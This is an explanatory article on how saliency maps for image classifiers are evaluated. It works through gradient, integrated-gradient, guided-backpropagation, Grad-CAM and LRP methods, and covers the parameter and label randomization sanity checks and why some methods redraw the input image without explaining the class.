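# How Saliency Maps Are Evaluated: Sanity Checks and Faithfulness Metrics

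## What a saliency map claims and why it is hard to check

A saliency map gives each pixel of an input image a score for how much it mattered to one output of a neural network. It is usually shown as a heat map over the image. If the network labels a photograph "dog", for example, the bright area might cover the dog's face. Engineers use these maps to look for faults in image classifiers, and some developers hope doctors will use them to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. There are many methods for making the maps, most of which send a signal backwards through the network. Different methods often produce different maps for the same image. Evaluating saliency maps means finding out which ones describe the network accurately, since a map can look convincing without doing so.

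### From an image to a class score and back

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and returns one number for each class on its list. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the usual design. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the layer below, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of responses that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then turns every negative response into zero. Some layers also keep only the largest response in each neighbourhood (max pooling), which shrinks the grid. The last few layers combine all the remaining responses into one unbounded number per class, the logit. A final step called softmax converts the logits S into probabilities P that add up to one:

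P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Either the logit S_c or the probability P_c can serve as the "class score", and the choice affects the map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit when they generated images that a network would score highly for a class, because the probability of a class can also rise when the other classes' logits fall. The gradient of P_c is P_c times the difference between the gradient of S_c and the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients, so a map for the probability of "dog" also depends on the logits of other classes, such as "cat". This gradient also approaches zero as the network becomes certain.

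The backward pass is also used to train networks. In training, a program measures the network's error on an example and uses the chain rule to work out, layer by layer from the last to the first, how the error would change with each weight. To make a saliency map, the program holds the weights fixed, starts from the class score instead of the error, and continues the calculation past the first layer to the image. This takes a single backward pass and gives one derivative for each colour value of each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues reduced the three values per pixel to one by keeping the largest absolute value.

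The justification for gradient saliency maps starts from a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. On this reading, a small change to a bright pixel changes the score a lot.

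### The methods

Below, S is the class score (a logit unless otherwise stated), x is the image, ∇S(z) is the gradient of the score at an image z, and × is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

The plain gradient, ∇S(x), is limited because it measures the slope only at the image itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have raised the output.

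Gradient × input is x × ∇S(x), which weights each slope by how bright the pixel is. On the flat example it is still zero. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets round this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image b, often all black, to the real one:

(x − b) × ∫₀¹ ∇S(b + α(x − b)) dα

With b = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. The entries of the map always add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. Sundararajan and colleagues state the method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, but the formula also works for a logit.

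DeconvNet and guided backpropagation change how the backward pass handles each ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input on the forward pass and r the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass. The plain gradient passes r on where z > 0 and sends zero elsewhere. DeconvNet, from Zeiler and Fergus, ignores z and passes r on where r > 0. Simonyan and colleagues showed that its other steps, which handle max pooling and apply flipped filters, match ordinary backpropagation. Guided backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, passes r on only where both z > 0 and r > 0. For example, if three ReLUs took in (2, −1, 3) and receive the backward signals (−1, 5, 4), the plain gradient sends down (−1, 0, 4), DeconvNet (0, 5, 4), and guided backpropagation (0, 0, 4). Springenberg and colleagues note that neither modified rule computes a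 true gradient. Guided backpropagation gives much sharper pictures than the plain gradient, for reasons that may have little to do with the network's decision.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take each feature map A_k there, average the gradient of the logit over its positions to get a weight α_k, and compute

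ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

For the VGG and AlexNet classifiers, Grad-CAM produces a coarse 14 × 14 grid and stretches it to the size of the image. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the stretched grid separates the two animals but cannot show details such as whiskers. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this grid by the guided backpropagation map to get fine detail inside the chosen region.

SmoothGrad can be applied to any of these methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the average of the maps E computed for N noisy copies of the image x, (1/N) Σ_i E(x + g_i), where each g_i is noise drawn from a normal distribution.

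Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the class score itself and shares it out downwards, layer by layer, by a fixed rule. In the version known as ε-LRP, a unit with relevance R hands the unit i below it the amount

R × a_i w_i / (Σ_j a_j w_j + ε)

where a_i is the lower unit's activation, w_i the connecting weight, and ε a small term that keeps the denominator away from zero. Each unit adds up what it gets from above. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review, report that ε-LRP equals gradient × input up to a scaling factor once one ignores ε, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof for networks with ReLUs and no added constants. So a result about gradient × input is often a result about LRP too.

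### Four pixels, worked by hand

A linear model with four input pixels illustrates the differences. With weights w = (1, −1, 1, −1) and input x = (4, 2, 1, 0.1), its score is 4 − 2 + 1 − 0.1 = 2.9. The plain gradient is w for every image. SmoothGrad also gives w, because adding noise to the input does not change a linear model's gradient. Gradient × input gives (4, −2, 1, −0.1). Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same map, because the gradient is w at every point on the path. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not apply, since the model has no ReLUs or feature maps.

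Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly include an extra factor of one half in their result for integrated gradients on a linear model. They apparently differentiated S(αx) with respect to x, which gives αw, instead of taking the gradient at the point αx, which is w. The halved map (2, −1, 0.5, −0.05) violates completeness, since it sums to 1.45 while the score rose by 2.9. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, because halving every entry doesn't change the ranking of the pixels.

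| Map for the four-pixel model | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Plain gradient, absolute value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input; integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Brightness of the image (no model used) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

### Faithful and plausible

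Each row of that table could appear on a slide as "what the model looked at", and a viewer could not choose among them by eye. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that people often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies equally to images. A map that outlines the dog is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network responded to the dog.

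They worry about explanations that are convincing but don't reflect the model's actual reasoning. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who assumes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, it may be worse than no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject two ways of checking faithfulness. The first is to have people rate the explanations. But people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already have to understand the model, so they would not need the explanation. The second is to test whether people do better at a task with the explanations than without them. Jacovi and Goldberg object with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users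 would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was random. This objection seems right about faithfulness, but it leaves open whether usefulness is what we should want from explanations.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must lose something, and there will always be an input where it goes wrong. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They think it is better to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

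### Why there is no true map to compare with

Anyone who holds a network's weights can compute its score for any image, but that does not settle which saliency map is right, because "mattered" has no agreed meaning. Even in the four-pixel model, whose weights are known, there are several defensible answers to how much pixel 4 mattered. By the plain gradient, pixels 4 and 1 tie, because the same small change to either moves the score by the same amount. Relative to a black image, pixel 4 contributes almost nothing. Relative to the baseline (1, 1, 1, 1), it contributes 0.9 in favour of the class, because a brighter pixel 4 would have lowered the score. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose score is near zero, but both of these baselines score exactly zero, so the advice does not decide between them.

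Saliency maps are even harder to check when pixels interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. A rival rule from the economics of cost sharing switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which assigns one half to each. Both maps sum to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one seems "somewhat subjective". Jacovi and Goldberg identify, but do not endorse, the underlying assumption that a heat map can be faithful only if the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The inputs do not contribute independently in min(x₁, x₂), and they rarely will in a deep network.

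Experiments do not cleanly settle whether a map is correct either. If we black out the pixels that a map ranks highest, the score may fall because the network was never trained on images with holes. We can also check whether the map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object, but the classifier may really use the background. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' pictures, of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. They report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between a faulty map, a faulty network and an artefact of altering the image.

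To get around this, they proposed axioms that any good method should satisfy and looked for the method that satisfies them. One axiom is completeness. Others require that a variable the function ignores gets zero, and that two networks with identical outputs get identical maps. These axioms rule out some methods, but fewer than it first appeared. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and they offer four repaired sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. But someone who rejects an axiom in the set has no reason to accept the method, and Wang and colleagues caution that the axioms may not be enough to guarantee a meaningful explanation. Completeness alone gives one equation for the 50,176 unknowns of a 224 × 224 map.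 Even an edge drawing satisfies it when multiplied by a constant that makes its values sum to the change in score.

### Maps made without the network

The edge drawing is a model-blind map, one that a program computes from the image alone or from no input at all. Such maps are the natural controls for any test of saliency. They cannot contain information about the network, so a real method's score is meaningful only if it beats theirs.

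Different blind maps reveal different weaknesses. Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp transitions in an image, with saliency maps for a trained ImageNet classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it, which is a reason not to judge maps by how crisp they look. A blob in the centre of the frame will do well on any test that rewards landing on the object, since photographers tend to put things in the middle. Random noise shows how much damage removing pixels does regardless of which ones are removed. A brightness map shows how much of a result comes from multiplying by the image. In the four-pixel model, all of it does once we take absolute values, as many displays do, because gradient × input then becomes (4, 2, 1, 0.1), which is the image itself.

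Controls of this kind also matter in studies with people. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues describe an experiment whose control group saw a map of what stands out in the picture, made independently of the model. This controlled for the possibility that people try harder when given any explanation.

### The kinds of test

Researchers have no true map to compare against, so they test for properties that a faithful map should have. Parameter randomization tests compare a method's maps before and after randomizing the network's weights. Label randomization tests compare maps from a network trained on true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore pixels in order of their saliency and track the class score. Retraining tests remove the most salient pixels from the training images too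 and train a new network on what remains. Known-answer tests compare the map with a region that a person has marked or with evidence that the experimenter planted. Sparseness metrics measure how few pixels hold most of a map's weight, and stability metrics measure how little the map changes when the image changes slightly. Other studies test the metrics themselves, for instance by checking whether different metrics rank saliency methods in the same order. Human studies measure whether people who have seen the maps can predict what the network will do.

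## How a backward pass can draw a sharp picture without explaining the decision

Given a photograph of a cat, guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable picture of the cat even when the network's weights are random and it has learned nothing about cats. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) attributed this to the backward pass, which under certain conditions approximately reconstructs the input photograph.

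### Rebuilding the image from random filters

The argument starts with a network small enough to analyse by hand. It has one layer of N convolutional filters, followed by a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. Every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Let y be one image patch, w_i the i-th filter, and V_i the weight that links filter i's response on that patch to the chosen logit. Filter i is active on the patch if w_i · y > 0.

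In the backward pass, the signal V_i reaches filter i's ReLU. The table shows the result of applying each method's ReLU rule to V_i, where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Signal that leaves the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1[w_i · y > 0] × V_i |
| DeconvNet | 1[V_i > 0] × V_i |
| Guided backpropagation | 1[w_i · y > 0] × 1[V_i > 0] × V_i |

The last step multiplies this signal by the filter w_i and adds the result to the map at the patch's position, so each patch of the map is a weighted sum of filters.

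For example, a two-pixel patch y = (3, 1) might pass through eight filters that together favour no direction: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). All eight sum to zero, but only (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active on this patch, and those four sum to (3, 1), which is the patch itself. The exact match is a coincidence, but the sum points toward the patch because the ReLU removes every filter that points away from it.

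Now suppose these four filters have weights 1, −1, −1 and 1 to the "cat" logit. The plain gradient is (1, −3), which is at right angles to the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the two negative weights and gives (2, −1). If the "dog" logit has the opposite weights, the plain gradient flips to (−1, 3), while guided backpropagation gives (1, 2). Both guided maps must lean towards the patch, because every active filter has a positive dot product with the patch, and so does any sum of active filters with positive weights. With two filters in each sum, the maps are 45 degrees from the patch, but with hundreds of filters, the components perpendicular to the patch largely cancel.

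Nie and colleagues calculate the average for normally distributed filters. Turn the axes so that one of them points along y. Along every other axis, an active filter is as likely to have a negative component as a positive one, so the average is zero. Along y, only the positive half of the bell curve survives, and it contributes c/√(2π). So

average of w_i × 1[w_i · y > 0] = c y / (√(2π) ‖y‖)

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. This average counts inactive filters as zeros. About half of the filters are inactive, so the average over the active ones alone is twice as large.

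The other factor is the weight V_i, which also averages c/√(2π) after the backward ReLU sets negative values to zero. V_i and w_i are independent, so each filter adds c²/(2π) × y/‖y‖ on average. The sum of these contributions grows in proportion to N while the random part grows only as √N, so the patch becomes visible with enough filters.

Without the backward ReLU, the average of V_i is zero, so positive and negative terms cancel and only the random part remains. The plain gradient of a random network is therefore noise. Nie and colleagues find a faint trace of the image in the variance of this noise, but the trace disappears after correcting an error in their proof, which puts inactive filters on the boundary plane instead of at zero. DeconvNet also gives noise in this network because, although its weights are positive, it includes the inactive filters, and the average over all filters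 is zero.

Nie and colleagues form the full image by laying the rebuilt patches side by side and adding them where they overlap. They assume that every patch has the same length ‖y‖, which isn't true of real photographs. Dividing by ‖y‖ makes a uniformly bright patch and a uniformly dim one come out identical, so the result is closer to the photograph with its brightness evened out than to the photograph itself. It still keeps the outlines that make the picture recognisable.

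### How many filters it takes

Nie and colleagues estimate that N must be on the order of p/ε² for the average over N filters to come within ε of its expected value, where p is the number of weights in a filter. They describe this as an upper bound. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 needs at most a few thousand filters. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes in all 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 colour image, so the same formula gives about 15 million units for that error.

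Nie and colleagues found that a convolutional network with random weights and 256 filters of size 7 × 7 gave a readable guided backpropagation map, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. They then shrank the image to 64 × 64 for the fully connected network and raised its hidden layer to 70,000 units, but its map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

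The estimate does not fully explain this last comparison. The large network had more than five units for every input number, while the small one had fewer than half as many filters as weights in each filter. Overlapping patches probably account for the rest. With a stride of 2, about a dozen 7 × 7 patches cover each pixel, and their errors partly average out.

### Pooling, depth and training

DeconvNet produces clear pictures on real networks, and Nie and colleagues attribute this to max pooling. Pooling keeps the largest response in each neighbourhood, which almost always comes from an active filter. The backward pass sends its signal only to these responses, so pooling does roughly the job of the forward ReLU that DeconvNet leaves out. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the random network, DeconvNet's noise turned into a readable picture. Unlike the ReLU, pooling also discards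 active responses that are smaller than a neighbour's, which may cause the texture in DeconvNet maps.

For deeper random networks, they argue that the signals reaching the first layer still behave like independent normal variables with mean zero, so the same analysis applies. This treats each weight as having no influence on whether its unit is active. That influence is tiny for one weight, but in the one-layer case it produces the picture when added up over many filters. Accounting for it at every layer would only strengthen the effect. A random 16-layer VGG network gave readable guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps, and a noisy plain gradient.

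After training, filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so flat patches activate few of them and drop out of the map, and higher layers remove more of the image. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. Because it depends on the trained filters, a guided map is not entirely independent of the model. They compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, and found the results very similar at first glance, except that guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

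This filtering depends on the image and the convolutional filters, but very little on the class. To explain why, Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 and found that their weights had nearly the same histogram. They infer that backpropagating from any unit in the layer produces nearly the same picture. This inference is the weakest step in the argument, because two sets of weights can have identical histograms and still differ at every position.

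Nie and colleagues gave a trained VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and drew maps for its highest logit and for other logits picked at random. The plain gradient map changed greatly from one logit to the next, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. The researchers also measured the distance between the maps for two random logits on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. This distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods, in both trained and randomly initialized networks.

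In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. Again the plain gradient map changed, while the other two barely did. This is weaker evidence for the plain gradient, since its map might have changed only because gradients are unstable under small changes to the image. It is good evidence against the other two methods, because they gave almost the same map for a right and a wrong answer.

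### Backward passes that forget the last layers

The sharp, clean maps of some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) have a different explanation. One popular version, known as the z⁺-rule or LRP-α1β0, keeps only positive contributions. A unit with relevance R passes to unit i below it

R × max(0, a_i w_i) / Σ_j max(0, a_j w_j)

where a and w are activations and weights, as in ε-LRP. Two related methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, use the same rule. For a given image these shares are fixed numbers, so moving down one layer means multiplying the list of relevances by a matrix that has no negative entries. The saliency map is a long product of such matrices, applied to a starting list that picks out the class.

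As products like this get longer, they tend to depend less on where the relevance started. In a simple example, every layer has two units. Each step down a layer sends 80% of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 20% to the second, and splits the second unit's relevance 30% and 70%. The table shows where the relevance ends up when all of it starts in the first unit at the top, and when all of it starts in the second.

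| Layers passed | All relevance starts on unit 1 | All relevance starts on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.563, 0.438) |
| 8 | (0.602, 0.398) | (0.598, 0.402) |

If unit 1 stood for "cat" and unit 2 for "dog", their maps would be almost identical after eight layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves a general version of this. If a sequence of matrices without negative entries converges to a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are orthogonal, the product of the sequence converges to a rank-one matrix c γᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives (γ · v) c, so every starting vector yields the same picture c, multiplied by some number. Saliency maps are usually rescaled for display, which discards the size of that number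 and leaves at most its sign.

The columns of the product span a cone. Each further matrix replaces them with mixtures whose weights are never negative, so the new columns stay inside the old cone. As more matrices are multiplied, the cone shrinks to a single line. The theorem excludes orthogonal columns because orthogonal columns with no negative entries share no non-zero position and may never mix. This matters for convolutions because a 1 × 1 filter never combines different positions in the image, so convergence happens separately at each position. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters do mix positions, but more slowly than fully connected layers.

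A real network has a limited number of layers, so the theorem leaves open how far the process gets. To measure this, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two different sets of random numbers and propagated each back to the image. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They used 200 images, with five random vectors per image, on VGG-16, the 50-layer ResNet-50, and a small six-layer network.

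The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method with a modified backward pass except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, though one LRP setting with a large weight on negative contributions converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even on the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999. The basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient × input in these networks, so it hardly counts as modified. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences down.

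Sixt and colleagues also tested the theory on DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. They predicted that it would converge without this exchange, and when they removed the exchange, it did. Ordinary gradients avoid convergence for a similar reason. Their matrices have negative entries, which can keep two vectors from converging.

For a picture containing a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z⁺-rule produced nearly the same map for both classes. Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct logit and a random one using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a patch-by-patch score that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

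Some developers had already noticed that these maps ignored the class and had proposed repairs. One repair applies the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-weighted rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, changing the class then changed how bright each region was, but not which details appeared inside it. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went largely unnoticed because ImageNet treats each photograph as containing one kind of object, so researchers rarely needed a map for a second. They add that the problem may do little harm in some uses, such as marking signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are informative and the scan contains no competing evidence.

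Their theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose backward ReLU makes the pass non-linear, and the theorem of Nie and colleagues covers only that method. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) treats both cases together. It shows that guided backpropagation, the z⁺-rule and a thresholded relative called RectGrad all remove terms that would pull the result away from the layer's input. In a random network with one hidden layer, these methods then approximately return the image if the filters are equally likely to point in any direction, as they can be under a normal distribution.

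Zheng and colleagues view these maps more favourably than the earlier authors did. They think the maps show what information from the image the network uses, rather than how important each pixel is. This seems a reasonable description of a partly filtered photograph, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the map explains the score of a particular class. With either kind of failure, we should also expect the maps to barely change when the network's later layers are randomized. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a modified backward pass that fails these sanity checks.

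### Edges from the architecture, outlines from the input

A plain gradient can look like an edge drawing too. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU at every position, and an output that adds up all the responses. Let a_ij be 1 if the unit at position (i, j) is active and 0 if not. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl, with k and l running over −1, 0 and 1

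The pixel values affect this formula only by determining which of the nine surrounding units are active, so the map can take at most 2⁹ = 512 different values. In an area of uniform colour, the nine units are either all active or all inactive, and the gradient is constant. The gradient changes where the pattern of active units changes, which tends to happen at edges.

In a one-dimensional version, suppose the unit at position j computes 2x_(j−1) + x_j − 2x_(j+1) on a row of pixels with value 1 on the left and 5 on the right. In both flat areas the units are active and the gradient is 1, even though one side is five times as bright. The step switches off two units, and the gradient at the four pixels around it becomes −1, −2, 2 and 3. A viewer would see a sharp line at the boundary. Yet the filter could be random, in which case the line would come from the image and the convolutional design.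 Adebayo and colleagues only conjecture that something similar happens in deeper networks.

Multiplying by the input preserves the outlines even more directly. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image, pixel by pixel, by random vectors instead of the gradient. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially for images that are mostly zero, such as MNIST's handwritten digits. Where the background is exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the gradient, so the map always shows the digit's silhouette. Inside the digit, random gradients give the products random signs, but a map of absolute values hides them and, on average, shows brighter pixels as more important.

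Gradient × input, LRP where it reduces to gradient × input, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all multiply by the input, so their maps depend on how the image is encoded. Dark areas vanish from the map if zero stands for black, and areas of average colour vanish if zero stands for the average colour.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The plain gradient seems to come out of all this fairly well, since it changes with the class and returns noise for a random network. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a problem with using it on logits. Take any function g of the image and add it to every logit, so that S_c(x) becomes S_c(x) + g(x). The probabilities stay the same, because softmax divides out the common factor:

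exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(g) exp(S_c) / (exp(g) Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c

The gradient of every logit, however, changes from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. If t is a drawing of a smiling face with the same dimensions as the image, then g(x) = t · x adds that face to the map of every class. With a large enough multiple of t, all the maps show little except the face, but the classifier still gives exactly the same probabilities for every image. Under one axiom, networks with identical outputs must get identical maps. Whether a map of the logits satisfies this axiom depends on whether "output" means the logits or the probabilities.

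This particular change does not affect the gradient of a probability or of the training loss, because g cancels. The same is true of integrated gradients computed on a probability. g also cancels in the difference between two logits, S_c − S_k, whose gradient need not shrink as the network becomes certain, unlike the gradient of a probability. This difference also addresses the more specific question of why the network favoured class c over class k.

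Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very small, high-frequency sine wave to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its gradient by an amount that grows with the wave's frequency. This weakness of loss gradients is less troubling, since the new function is steep almost everywhere and the gradient describes it correctly.

Both constructions show that one can add such functions to a network, but not that ordinary training does so. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly. They point out that one can read a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of its class. The gradient of the logit then shows how to change an image to make it more typical of the class, according to an implicit model of images that the network was not deliberately trained to learn. They suggest that maps look sensible when this implicit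 model resembles the real distribution of images.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested this by training 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra penalties that moved the hidden model closer to the data or further away. The closer models had cleaner gradients, and those pushed away had the noisiest. Both penalties lowered accuracy, from 78.0% for the standard network to 72.2% for the one trained to match the data and 74.9% for the one trained not to, so accuracy did not track gradient quality. This fits the idea that logit gradients reflect something other than the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers, which goes further than the evidence requires when logit differences are available.

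In one experiment, they replaced the pixels that a map ranked as least important with the image's mean value and measured how well the standard network still classified the images. Maps from the network trained to match the data preserved accuracy better than the standard network's own gradients. So a map from a different network can beat a network's own gradient on a pixel-removal test.

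## Replacing the weights or the labels and comparing the maps

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised the parameter and label randomization tests to check this. The experimenter applies the same saliency method to the same image in the intact network and in one with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, then measures how similar the two maps are. High similarity suggests that the method's maps don't reflect what the network learned.

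### Randomizing the weights

The main version of the parameter test is cascading randomization:

1. Draw a saliency map for a test image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, which outputs the logits, with random numbers, and draw the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer below while leaving the layers above it random, and continue down to the first layer.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

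The second version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else. This shows which layers a map depends on. Cascading randomization shows this less clearly because the layers randomized in earlier steps stay randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and got the same results with a uniform distribution. The largest network they tested was Inception v3, a deep convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% test accuracy and the fully connected one reached 98.7%.

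### Training on shuffled labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained a network on these images until it predicted more than 95% of the permuted labels. A large enough network can do this by memorizing the label of each image, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance because there is no pattern to learn. The researchers then drew maps for the same test images with this network and with one of the same architecture trained on the true labels.

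"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's map stays the same when the model is retrained on these diagnoses, the map did not explain the relationship between the scan and its correct diagnosis.

The label test still uses a trained network, so it is a subtler change than random weights. It is also harder to interpret. One anonymous reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, was not fully convinced by the reasoning, because the features that help a network memorize an image could be the same ones that help classify it. A network that memorizes a particular 3 presumably has to use its strokes, so a map that highlights the strokes could be faithful to both networks. Adebayo and colleagues also ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where most of the image is empty and a map has little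 besides the object to highlight.

### Measuring how much a map changed

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, one using the signed values and the other the absolute values. Spearman's correlation replaces the values in each map with their ranks and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The third is SSIM. The fourth cuts each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, builds a histogram of the edge directions in each cell (a "histogram of oriented gradients", or HOG), and correlates the histograms of the two maps. They used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because both suit natural images better than digits on an empty background.

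To find out what a low score looks like, the researchers compared saliency maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four measures gave scores within 0.005 of zero. There is no agreed score at which a method passes, so the verdicts below rest on the researchers' reading of the curves and pictures.

### What happened to each method

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected when the network had trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing, though not all the measures support this for Grad-CAM. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed as high as that of guided backpropagation, which failed.

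Guided backpropagation maps barely changed at any stage of weight randomization in any of the networks, or when the researchers randomized any single layer. One would expect this from a backward pass that partly rebuilds the image. For example, Adebayo and colleagues drew the maps for a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones and for a copy with completely random weights, and could see no difference between the two. The method did slightly better on the label test. Its maps of a digit changed, but they still assigned positive importance to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily take them for a sensible explanation.

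Adebayo and colleagues report the same failure for Guided Grad-CAM, but this result is less certain. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM grid, so its maps should change when the grid does, at least where the new grid is zero. A NIPS reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submitted paper looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures beside them, even in a corner where Grad-CAM gave zero. If the code skipped the multiplication, the Guided Grad-CAM result just repeats the one for guided backpropagation.

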